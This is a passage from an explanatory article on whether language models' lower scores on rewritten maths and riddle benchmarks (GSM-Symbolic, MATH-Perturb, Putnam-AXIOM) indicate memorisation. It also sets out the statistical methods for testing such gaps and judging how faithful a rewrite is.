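| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Only the first two columns of scores compare the same task. In the other three, the problems are longer or contain a distraction. A lower score there doesn't suggest that the model had memorised the original problems, because those changes could also lower the score of a model that had never seen GSM8K.

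### New names and numbers

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the 50 variant scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. Without contamination, the original score should fall on the low side about as often as the high side.

Most of the drops were modest. Gemma2-9b-it lost 8 points and Phi-3-mini lost 4. The largest published drop, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, is probably a mistake, because the results list the same variant score and standard deviation for the model's instruction-tuned version, which had scored only 33% on the original problems. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant effect in 8, which did not include Gemma-7b.

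A model's score also varied between sets of variants, even though every set required the same steps. The best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, a variation that a single published GSM8K score does not show.

To find out what caused the drops, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, only the numbers, or both. Scores stayed much closer to those on the original problems when only the names changed. Changing the numbers lowered the scores more and spread them further apart. This is consistent with memorisation, because a memorised answer is still correct after the names change but usually wrong after the numbers change.

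Arithmetic mistakes could also explain a lower score on the variants, which require new calculations and have more three-digit answers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's working and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a question needs four calculations, that difference would lower the score by about 2 points, a quarter of the model's drop.

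### Longer problems and irrelevant clauses

The researchers also changed the length of the problems. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. With one clause removed, the first rate applies throughout and the call costs $36. A clause added to the original lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A further clause gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, which reduces the cost to $18.

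Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell by 5 points from the shortest version to the standard one, then by another 11 with one added clause and another 26 with two. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, as they would expect if models match problems to patterns instead of reasoning. But they note that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step, so the rate of decline is hard to interpret. o1-preview's accuracy was no lower on the longest version (94.0%) than on the shortest (93.6%).

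The most striking results came from GSM-NoOp, which adds a statement to each problem that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested did worse on this set. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%, and even o1-preview fell to 77.4%.

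The researchers included examples in the prompt, either eight solved versions of the same question without the distraction or eight other questions that each contained one. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3 improved little or not at all, though some weaker models did much better after seeing the same question solved.

Some distractions are less obviously irrelevant than small kiwis. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves" and 2 muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation, but both o1 models left the donated food out of the comparison. People who set problems rarely mention an irrelevant plan, so the models may have misread the question rather than failed to calculate. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no scores for people on these problems.

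In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) later located the failure inside Llama-3.3-70B, a model that processes text in 80 layers. The original GSM-NoOp set was never released, so they built their own version. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's internal state just before it gave its answer. Up to about layer 22, the classifiers could detect names and objects from the story. The problem's numbers became readable at layer 40 and the final answer by layer 80.

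Qu and Gomes looked for where the model decides which operations to perform by copying internal states from one problem to another that differed by one operation. The results suggested that this planning happens in layers 22 to 36. The irrelevant clauses disrupted it, so a model can follow an orderly procedure and still plan the wrong operation. Adjusting the strength of a small group of attention heads, the components that pass information between words, corrected about half of the failures.

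Models trained to reason at length still lose accuracy when a problem contains irrelevant information. When *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting statements to Bangla word problems, reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points, while Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small standard model, lost 40.7 on one set. The best reasoning model in that test, Qwen 3-8B, is also small, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

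### Do these results show that models can't reason?

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal. They hypothesise that current language models can't do this and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

In an appendix replying to critics, the researchers explain why they consider even small variations telling. If only the names in a problem change, a model that truly reasons should either solve every version or fail every version. But Gemma2-9b sometimes failed on renamed versions of problems it had solved.

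That shows the model is unreliable, but not why. It may have memorised the original, or it may have a sound method that it sometimes misapplies. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that people make slips too. They believe such slips are very rare on simple sums, but they didn't measure this.

The templates are also poorly suited to separating reasoning from imitation because every variant has the same solution steps as the original, as with the pencil template. The scores depend only on the final answer, so a wrong answer doesn't show which part of the process failed.

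The results for the strongest models are hard to reconcile with the conclusion. When the names and numbers changed, GPT-4o lost 0.1 points and o1-mini gained 1.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause and found that it got worse on problems with two. They took this as a sign that more training data wouldn't improve reasoning. But o1-preview already solved 94% of the problems with two added clauses, so whatever held back the smaller models wasn't a limit of language models in general.

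### Harder problems

GPT-4o and the o1 models had little room to improve on grade-school problems, so other researchers turned to competition mathematics. In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, and wrote programs that generate variants of 100 of them. In one problem about spirals on a grid, the program changes the grid size from 2011 to 4680, which changes the answer from 10,053 to 23,398.

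o1-preview scored 51% on the 100 original problems and averaged 43% on the variants over five snapshots. GPT-4o fell from 30% to 22%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell only from 28% to 27%. Of the 21 models in the paper's detailed results, 18 did worse on the variants. The abstract reports a drop of 19.6 points for o1-preview, which doesn't match these paired scores.

Only 37 of the 100 programs change the numbers. The other 63 rename the variables and reword the question but keep the same answer, so a model that recognises the problem can still answer correctly from memory. When Gulati and colleagues fine-tuned a model to simulate contamination, its score rose from 23% to 80% on the originals and from 12% to 33% on the variants. They attribute the difference between originals and variants to memorisation, but memorisation may also explain part of the rise on the variants.

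In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve PhD students took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and wrote two new versions of each. The simple version can be solved with the same method as the original. The hard version looks almost the same but needs a different, more difficult method. Both versions have different answers from the original. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models wrote out their working but did not run code.

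| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The last row shows what memorisation looks like. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from the part of MATH intended for training and 115 from the test set. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the training originals but only 5.2% of the test originals. On the simple versions, which changed the problems' details, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared. Developers are allowed to train on those problems, but the result confirms that a simple change can expose memorised answers. The same comparison showed no sign of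 memorisation in o1-mini, which scored over 93% on both groups before and after the change.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions, as expected, since those problems are harder, so Huang and colleagues had to read the wrong answers to look for memorisation. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten at a round table, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are put in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the two conditions as equivalent and answered 1/12.

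In another case, the original task is to find all solutions of an equation, and the hard version is to find the smallest solution of a similar one. In 20 attempts, o1-mini failed five times, each time by listing all the solutions. Huang and colleagues estimate that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but they read only 20 errors per model. The models almost never reproduced an old solution word for word. More often, they applied a familiar method to a problem it no longer fitted, which is a different fault from having seen the test.

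In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) tested 18 models on five variants of each of the 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Four variants only rename the problem's variables, in one case with random strings of letters. The fifth changes the setting and the answer but keeps the overall plan of the proof. Renaming lowered scores slightly, while the fifth variant lowered them much more, for both strong and weak models.

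Keeping the plan doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, however. In one original problem, the task is to find the best proportions for a buoy made of two cones, and the answer is a neat (2/5)√5. The new version has a single cone, and its answer is a root of a cubic equation, about 1.552. Hao and colleagues also note that most pre-2017 problems were available only as scans of printed books, so web crawls are unlikely to have included accurate copies. If so, memorised text can explain only part of the drop, and the rest probably reflects harder algebra or trouble adapting a plan to a new setting.

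### Which gaps have closed?

For the strongest models, the gap between original problems and variants with new names and numbers had largely closed on grade-school mathematics by late 2024. On MATH problems it had closed for o1-mini and o1-preview by early 2025, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still lost 5 or 6 points. Huang and colleagues found nothing like the gaps of 58% to 80% from functional MATH, which they see as progress. Part of the improvement comes from their testing method, which let models write out their working and had them solve only one new version at a time. But even as a percentage decrease, GPT-4o's loss on the simple versions is only about 7%.

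Rewording problems now also seems to matter little. Hao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Golikov and colleagues, who made 13 kinds of textual change to AIME problems and found that frontier models were largely unaffected.

The Putnam results are less settled. The 8-point drops for o1-preview and GPT-4o come from 100 problems, and both models are now about two years old. There seem to be no published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on GSM-Symbolic, Putnam-AXIOM or MATH-Perturb, so it isn't known whether the remaining gaps on irrelevant clauses and hard changes have closed too. Current models are much better at competition mathematics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rates the difficulty of competition problems from 1 (a school word problem) to 10. By the time of GPT-5, several models scored above 95% at each level from 2 to 5.

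## When does a lower score on fresh items indicate memorisation?

Most models scored lower on the templated versions of MATH and GSM8K, but memorised answers are only one possible reason. To attribute the drop to memorisation, an evaluator needs fresh items that are as hard as the originals, the same test format, and a gap larger than chance would produce. The same format means the same instructions, worked examples, tools, number of attempts, and method of extracting the answer from the model's reply. Functional MATH did not meet the format condition, because it compared one attempt at each original with success on all four versions.

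### From a gap to a share of recalled answers

If these conditions hold, a short calculation turns the gap into a rough estimate of how much the model memorised. Let m be the share of original items that the model answers from memory, and c its accuracy on fresh items. Suppose that recalled answers are always right and that the model solves the other originals at the same rate as fresh items. Then:

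original score = m + (1 − m)c

Since c is the fresh score, this rearranges to:

m = (original score − fresh score) / (1 − fresh score)

If a model scores 90% on the originals and 80% on fresh items, m is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, so half its answers to the originals came from memory. If it scores 50% and 40%, the gap is still ten points, but m is 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17. The results differ because recall raises the score only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. A model that solves 80% of fresh items could have solved most of the memorised ones anyway, so it must recall many answers to gain ten points.

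The formula assumes that the model is as likely to have memorised a hard question as an easy one. If it had memorised only questions it couldn't otherwise solve, memorising 10% of the questions would explain scores of 90% and 80%. But every correct answer could also have come from memory, including those the model could have worked out. Without the assumption, m could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 given these two scores.

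The formula also assumes that memory has no effect on the fresh items, but a model may recognise a familiar question and give the old answer, which is now wrong. If it did this every time, the fresh score would be (1 − m)c and the gap would equal m. Scores of 90% and 80% would then mean that the model had memorised 10% of the originals, not 50%. Errors in recall raise the estimate instead. If memory had no effect on the fresh items but only 95% of recalled answers were right, m would be 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67.

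For the GSM-Symbolic scores, the formula gives 0.38 for Gemma2-9b-it, 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for o1-preview. For o1-mini it gives −0.27, but a share can't be negative. The estimate is very unstable when the fresh score is close to 100%, because the formula then divides by a small number. If o1-preview had missed three more of the 100 original questions, the formula would give 0.04 instead of 0.45.

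### Why a gap of zero does not prove clean training

By the same equation, the gap equals m(1 − c), so it shrinks as a model gets better at the task. If a model recalls half the originals, the gap is 30 points when it solves 40% of fresh items but only 1 point when it solves 98%, which is very hard to detect. A strong model can therefore have memorised much of an easy benchmark and still score almost as well on fresh items.

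Memorisation can also raise the score on fresh items when a variant keeps the original answer or solution steps. Most of the Putnam-AXIOM programs keep the original answer.

A gap can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the model. Fresh items may be easier than the originals, for example because the generator discards most questions with awkward divisions. The original answer key may also contain mistakes. If 5% of the answers in that key are wrong and the fresh key is fully correct, a model that solves 90% of the questions without memorisation would score 90% on the fresh items but about 85.5% on the originals. Memorisation could then add about 4.5 points to the original score before any gap appeared.

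Sometimes a model has seen the test but its score isn't inflated, so a zero gap between its scores on the original and fresh items is accurate. This was true of the models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on up to ten copies of MATH.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose a model solves an original question and 35 of its 50 variants. The difference for that template is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the model had failed the original, the difference would be −0.7. The gap is the average of these differences over all the templates, and its standard error is:

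standard error = s / √T

The standard error of the gap is s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the per-template score differences and T is the number of templates. With 100 templates and a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.03, or 3 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about 6 points on either side of the measured gap, so a gap of 10 points is clearly above zero but a gap of 4 is not.

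The formula counts templates, not questions, because variants of one template are not independent. A model that can handle the pencil problem will probably solve most versions of it, so the fiftieth version adds little information. Treating 5,000 variants as 5,000 independent questions would give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points for a score of 80%, which would make the result look far more precise than it is.

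Writing more variants per template makes the score difference more precise, but only up to a point. Suppose a model has no memory of the originals and has the same chance p of solving any version of a given template. With V variants, the variance of the difference between its score on the original and its mean score on the variants is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/V) for each template. If p(1 − p) averages 0.09, the standard error for 100 templates is 4.2 points with one variant each, 3.1 with ten and just over 3.0 with fifty. It never falls below 3.0, because each template still has only one original question, and whether the model solves it is partly luck.

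Using more templates does reduce the error. Halving it takes 400 templates, and turning all 1,319 GSM8K test questions into templates would reduce it to about 0.8 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about (2.8 × s / gap)² templates. If s is 0.30, that is 71 templates for a gap of 10 points, 282 for 5 points and 1,764 for 2 points.

Comparing each original with its own variants is efficient because it cancels out differences in difficulty between templates. If an evaluator instead compared 100 originals with 100 unrelated fresh questions, and the model scored about 80% on both, the standard error of the difference would be 5.7 percentage points. These figures may be too low for a small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas understate uncertainty when a benchmark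 has fewer than a few hundred items.

### Was the drop on GSM-Symbolic larger than chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether each model's 50 variant scores differed from its score on the 100 original questions, which they treated as exact. They found a significant difference for nearly all the models they checked, except Llama3-8B and GPT-4o. This method leaves out the uncertainty in the original score. For Gemma2-9b-it, the variant scores have a standard deviation of 3.0, so their average has a standard error of only 0.42, and the 7.9-point drop is almost 19 times that. But if the model had missed four more of the original questions, the drop would have been about half as large.

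Ivanova and two colleagues (*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) allowed for uncertainty in both scores and, using the published totals, found a significant difference for only 4 of the 25 models. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the variants, while Llama3-8b did better. Two of these results are probably errors in the published table, where Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b each have the same variant score as their instruction-tuned version. When Długosz and colleagues reran those two base models, Gemma-7b's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama3-8b went from a gain of 13.6 points to a loss of 7.6.

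The ICLR Blogposts analysis also tested for a general decline, using two sets of seven models chosen to be as unrelated as possible. The evidence was weak, with p-values of 0.047 for the larger models and 0.078 for the smaller ones. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

Chance also explains why scores varied so much between sets of variants. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 independent questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The differences of 12 to 15 points that Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking are smaller than that.

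Mirzadeh and colleagues respond in an appendix, accepting that their results are not significant under these assumptions. But they reject the assumptions and say that extensive statistical testing adds little to their main argument. They describe a pupil who always solves grade-school problems and never solves high-school ones. On a test with ten of each, the pupil scores 50% every time, whereas treating every question as a coin flip predicts scores that vary. They think a true reasoner would be just as consistent as the pupil.

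Questions do differ in difficulty, and the paired standard error allows for this. A pupil who could solve either every version of a question or none would score the same on the original and fresh versions of each template, so the difference and its standard error would both be zero. But the language models solved some versions of a question and failed others, so their original scores depended partly on which version happened to be in GSM8K. A significance test has to allow for that.

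### A model that allows for differences between templates

Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the models again and had the result for every question, so they could compare originals and variants within each template. They used a generalised linear mixed model, a kind of regression suited to grouped data with yes-or-no outcomes. For a question from template t, it predicts the probability p of a correct answer as follows:

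log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + u(t)

Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u(t) raises or lowers the prediction for every question from the same template, which separates the template's difficulty from the effect of rewriting. The quantity of interest, b, measures how the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p), change between an original and a variant from the same template.

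Phi-2's odds of solving a variant were 0.23 times its odds of solving the original. At that ratio, a 60% chance of solving an original would fall to about 26% on a variant. Phi-2's overall score fell less, from 60.0% to 39.7%, because it almost always solved some templates and almost never solved others.

To estimate the uncertainty, Długosz and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of whole templates, with repeats allowed, and fitted the statistical model to each one. Sampling whole templates kept each original together with its variants. The drop was significant for 8 of the 20 models, but testing 20 models at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm. After a standard correction for this (Holm-Bonferroni), only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

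These results don't show that the other models were unaffected. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, with an average drop of 5.3 points across all 20, and a test with only 100 templates will often miss a drop of that size. But the 19 declines are not independent of each other. Many of the models are related, and all answered the same questions, so slightly harder variants would have lowered most of their scores together.

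### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants contain larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of 0.12, which means that for some cut-off value, the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals than in the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded that the range of numbers did not grow significantly, but they looked at the sizes of the answers, not at the numbers in the questions.

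The example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, for instance, can't produce the original question. According to the ICLR Blogposts analysis, that question involves 62 toys, of which 14 are bouncy balls. The template draws the total from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200.

Ivanova and her colleagues estimated the effect of these ranges by measuring how often two models got simple additions right. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original numbers. That is a difference of 4.5 points, compared with the model's actual drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. The Phi estimate is probably too high. It implies that arithmetic mistakes alone would make more than 13% of the answers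 wrong with the smaller numbers, but Phi-3.5-mini got only 12% of the original questions wrong for any reason.

Długosz and colleagues tested the effect of larger numbers across all 100 templates. They measured each question's "digit load", γ, by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in its text. The original pencil question contains the numbers 4, 6, 4 and 5, which gives a γ of 2.68. A variant with 12 boxes of 15 pencils, 20 given away and 10 friends has a γ of 4.56. They then added this measure to the equation, adjusted so that its average is zero:

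log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + d × γ + u(t)

This equation was fitted to the eight models with significant drops. In four of them, larger numbers were associated with worse results. For Phi-2, making one number ten times larger reduced the odds of a correct answer by about a quarter. With γ in the equation, the drop on the variants was no longer significant for four of the eight: Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2b, Gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1.

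A drop can remain even when it is no longer statistically significant. Once the equation allowed for number size, Phi-3.5-mini's odds of answering a variant correctly rose from 0.33 to 0.59 times its odds on the original, so larger numbers may explain much of its drop. Gemma-2b's rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of its estimated drop remained, although it was no longer statistically significant.

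### Five ways of asking the same questions

To find out why these eight models did worse on the variants, Długosz and colleagues asked the questions in five formats. Each prompt contained the same eight example problems, and only the instructions and the layout of the example solutions changed.

The original prompt tells the model to think step by step. A reworded prompt gives the same solutions in different words, and a structured prompt lists the known quantities and the goal before the calculation. The other two prompts ask for a Python function, one with that structure and one without, and a Python interpreter does the arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the originals, then on the variants, for five of the models.

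| Model | Original prompt | Reworded | Structured | Code | Structured code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 | 60.0 / 39.7 | 45.0 / 37.0 | 63.0 / 46.0 | 63.0 / 66.6 | 66.0 / 63.8 |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 / 12.0 | 21.0 / 10.9 | 12.0 / 14.5 | 14.0 / 13.4 | 16.0 / 13.4 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 / 61.1 | 67.0 / 61.5 | 72.0 / 71.2 | 68.0 / 65.8 | 68.0 / 67.9 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 / 75.1 | 73.0 / 68.7 | 78.0 / 77.7 | 75.0 / 78.9 | 78.0 / 79.6 |
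| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 / 47.4 | 21.0 / 16.6 | 16.0 / 13.2 | 48.0 / 55.1 | 49.0 / 49.9 |

Phi-2 scored significantly lower on variants than on originals in all three text formats. When it wrote code, it did about equally well on both, so it could set up both kinds of problem. Długosz and colleagues conclude that its weakness is arithmetic with larger numbers, but memorisation could still be involved. When Phi-2 had to do the sums itself, it lost far more accuracy on the variants than on the originals, and allowing for the size of the numbers reduced this effect only slightly. Weak arithmetic should cause errors on the originals too, unless the model has memorised some of the worked solutions and can copy the results from them.

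Gemma-2b's gap disappeared with the structured prompt. Długosz and colleagues suggest that listing the quantities helps the model match each number to its object. The support for that explanation is weak, because most of the change came from the originals, where the model's score fell from 21% to 12%, or nine questions out of 100, while its score on the variants rose by less than 4 points.

Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral had significant gaps only with the original prompt, and the size of the numbers did not explain the gaps. These are the two models for which Długosz and colleagues find no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

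Llama-3-8B lost more than half its accuracy in the two new text formats, often returning an empty answer. Długosz and colleagues compare this to the trouble people have doing two tasks at once, since the model had to follow an unfamiliar layout while solving the problem. Because a change of format can lower accuracy this much, originals and fresh items need the same format. An evaluator who gave this model the originals in the usual format and the variants in the structured one would have measured a gap of 42 points, almost all of it due to the layout.

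The remaining three models had little or no significant gap in the new formats. Phi-3.5-mini's gap was barely significant with the simple code prompt (p = 0.0495), and only before any correction for multiple tests.

Długosz and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses, because they did not examine the models' internals and can't rule out that some models are very sensitive to formatting. Their measure of digit load ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of operation. They tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models in the original study and any newer models, so their results may not apply to current frontier systems.

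### Checking whether the new version is fair

A question can become unfair without becoming longer or using bigger numbers. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines this problem for irrelevant clauses like the one about small kiwis. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the clauses for a new set of questions. GPT-5.5 judged whether each clause was irrelevant or might reasonably change the answer, and accepted only 117 of 945 as irrelevant.

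On the full set, GPT-4o's accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 accepted questions, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by at most 2 points, which is within the range of chance. Many of the earlier errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. But the filter could also have made the test too easy, since a language model chose the clauses it found clearly irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first judge, so the two models often disagreed about what counts as irrelevant. On the questions that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted, the drops were also within the range of chance.

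Another way to check difficulty is to give both versions to people. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, did this with 30 well-known riddles. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick and the obvious answer is right. The researchers gave both versions of each riddle to nine language models, ten times each. They also recruited 100 adults, who each answered three original and three altered riddles.

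| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models (average of nine) | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered riddles much easier, so the models' 34-point drop is hard to attribute to difficulty. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the human score on the originals shows how hard they are for someone who has to work them out.

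These figures count any logically valid answer as correct, because some riddles turned out to have more than one. When the researchers accepted only the intended answer, people still did better on the altered versions, scoring 77.4% compared with 36.7% on the originals. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there wasn't.

A model that fails an altered riddle may have remembered the original answer, or it may just have learned to expect a trick whenever a question sounds like a riddle. Fascendini and colleagues tested for memorisation directly by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the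 altered version (odds ratio 0.76).

This is stronger evidence of memorisation than the drop alone, because a general expectation of tricks would not depend on how well the model had memorised a particular riddle. The second effect is fairly small, though, so memorisation of individual riddles probably explains only part of the drop. The models answered without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before replying, and might do better with it. Even without it, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised most of the altered riddles as straightforward and had the smallest drop.

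The recall formula would not work for these riddles because it assumes that both versions are equally difficult and that memory has no effect on the new one. Here, a remembered answer is usually wrong for the new version. Human scores can't fully replace a test on clean models, because what is easy for people may be hard for a language model. Dekoninck and colleagues account for difficulty by comparing against other models, although those may be contaminated too.

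### Counting changes in both directions

A change in the total score can hide larger changes in which questions the model gets right. In *RTL-BenchLS*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked their benchmark of chip-design problems for contamination by rewriting each specification in a different style without changing its meaning. They then counted the problems that a model had solved from the original text but failed after the rewrite.

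CodeV-R1, a model trained for chip design, solved 4.24% of the problems before the rewrite but failed them afterwards. Its overall score still rose by 5.52 points, so it must have solved another 9.76% only after the rewrite. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern on RTLLM, an older benchmark of 50 designs. After the rewrite, it failed two problems it had previously solved, solved three it had previously failed, and scored 2 points higher overall.

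A model can lose problems by chance, though Wang and colleagues treat the losses as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, whether original or rewritten. It will solve the original and fail the rewrite 9% of the time, and do the opposite equally often. Counting only the losses would make this model look contaminated. Functional MATH's reasoning gap has the same fault.

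Memorisation should produce more losses (problems solved only in the original version) than gains (problems solved only in the rewritten version). If rewriting has no effect, each problem whose result changes is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so the difference between losses and gains has a standard deviation equal to the square root of their total. On VerilogEval, a benchmark of 156 problems, the model QiMeng-SALV solved 80 problems in both versions, failed 57 in both, lost 10 and gained 9. With 19 changes the standard deviation is about 4.4, so a difference of 1 is no evidence of memorisation. With 14 losses and 5 gains, the difference would have been just over two standard deviations.

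This test still depends on the rewrite being as clear as the original. CodeV-R1's gains far outnumbered its losses, which suggests that the new wording made some problems easier for it, and that could have masked an effect of memorisation on others. The total score can also stay the same because gains and losses cancel out, so studies of rewritten benchmarks also measure fidelity, the extent to which a clean model gets the same questions right and wrong before and after the rewrite. Running the original specifications a second time would show how many results change by chance.

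## Does rewriting a benchmark undo contamination?

Writing a good test from scratch is expensive. GPQA, a set of 448 science questions written by domain experts, cost more than $120,000. It is much cheaper to reword an old benchmark, or to have a language model write new questions based on it, in the hope that memorised answers will no longer help.

A lower score after rewriting doesn't show that the rewrite removed the effect of contamination. Suppose a contaminated model scores 90% on the original questions and 75% on the rewritten ones. If it would have scored 75% on the originals without contamination, the rewrite may have removed the whole advantage. If it would have scored 60%, half the advantage remains. If it would have scored 85%, the rewrite has probably made the test harder. Rewriting can make a test much harder. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, cite a reanalysis by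 Xiao and Cheng in which uncontaminated models lost about 21 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from paraphrasing alone.

To tell whether rewriting a benchmark undoes contamination, we need to know what the same model would have scored without contamination. A benchmark can't be removed from a trained model, so in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with models that appeared to be uncontaminated and contaminated them on purpose.

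### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues compare results question by question. Besides fidelity, the agreement between a clean model's results before and after the rewrite, they measure contamination resistance, which is how far a model's results on the rewritten benchmark stay the same after it is trained on the original:

fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on original, clean model on rewrite)

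resistance = 1 − H(clean model on rewrite, contaminated model on rewrite)

H is the normalised Hamming distance, the share of questions on which two lists of results differ. The invented example below has five questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean model, original | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
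| Clean model, rewrite | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Contaminated model, original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Contaminated model, rewrite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |

The clean model's results on the original and the rewrite differ only on question 4, so fidelity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. On the rewrite, the clean and contaminated models' results differ only on question 3, so resistance is also 0.8.

The rewrite lowers the contaminated model's score from 100% to 60%, the same as the clean model's score on the original. The scores match because two faults cancel out in the average. Memory still helps the contaminated model on question 3, and question 4 has become too hard. Earlier studies often treated matching scores as success.

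A good rewrite needs both high fidelity and high resistance, because either measure is easy to maximise alone. An unchanged benchmark has a fidelity of 1, and replacing GSM8K with history questions would probably give high resistance.

### Twenty ways to rewrite five benchmarks

Sun and colleagues screened 14 open models with three contamination tests and kept the 10 that passed all of them on every benchmark. The models had between 3 and 34 billion parameters. Some passed narrowly. One test compared a benchmark's published order with shuffled orders and counted a p-value below 0.05 as contamination. Qwen2.5-14B had p-values between 0.053 and 0.072 on three benchmarks. If it had already seen those questions, further training on them would have changed its results less than if they had been new to it.

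RepliQA, one of the five benchmarks, came out in December 2024, too late for these models to have trained on it, and its questions are about people and places that don't exist. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

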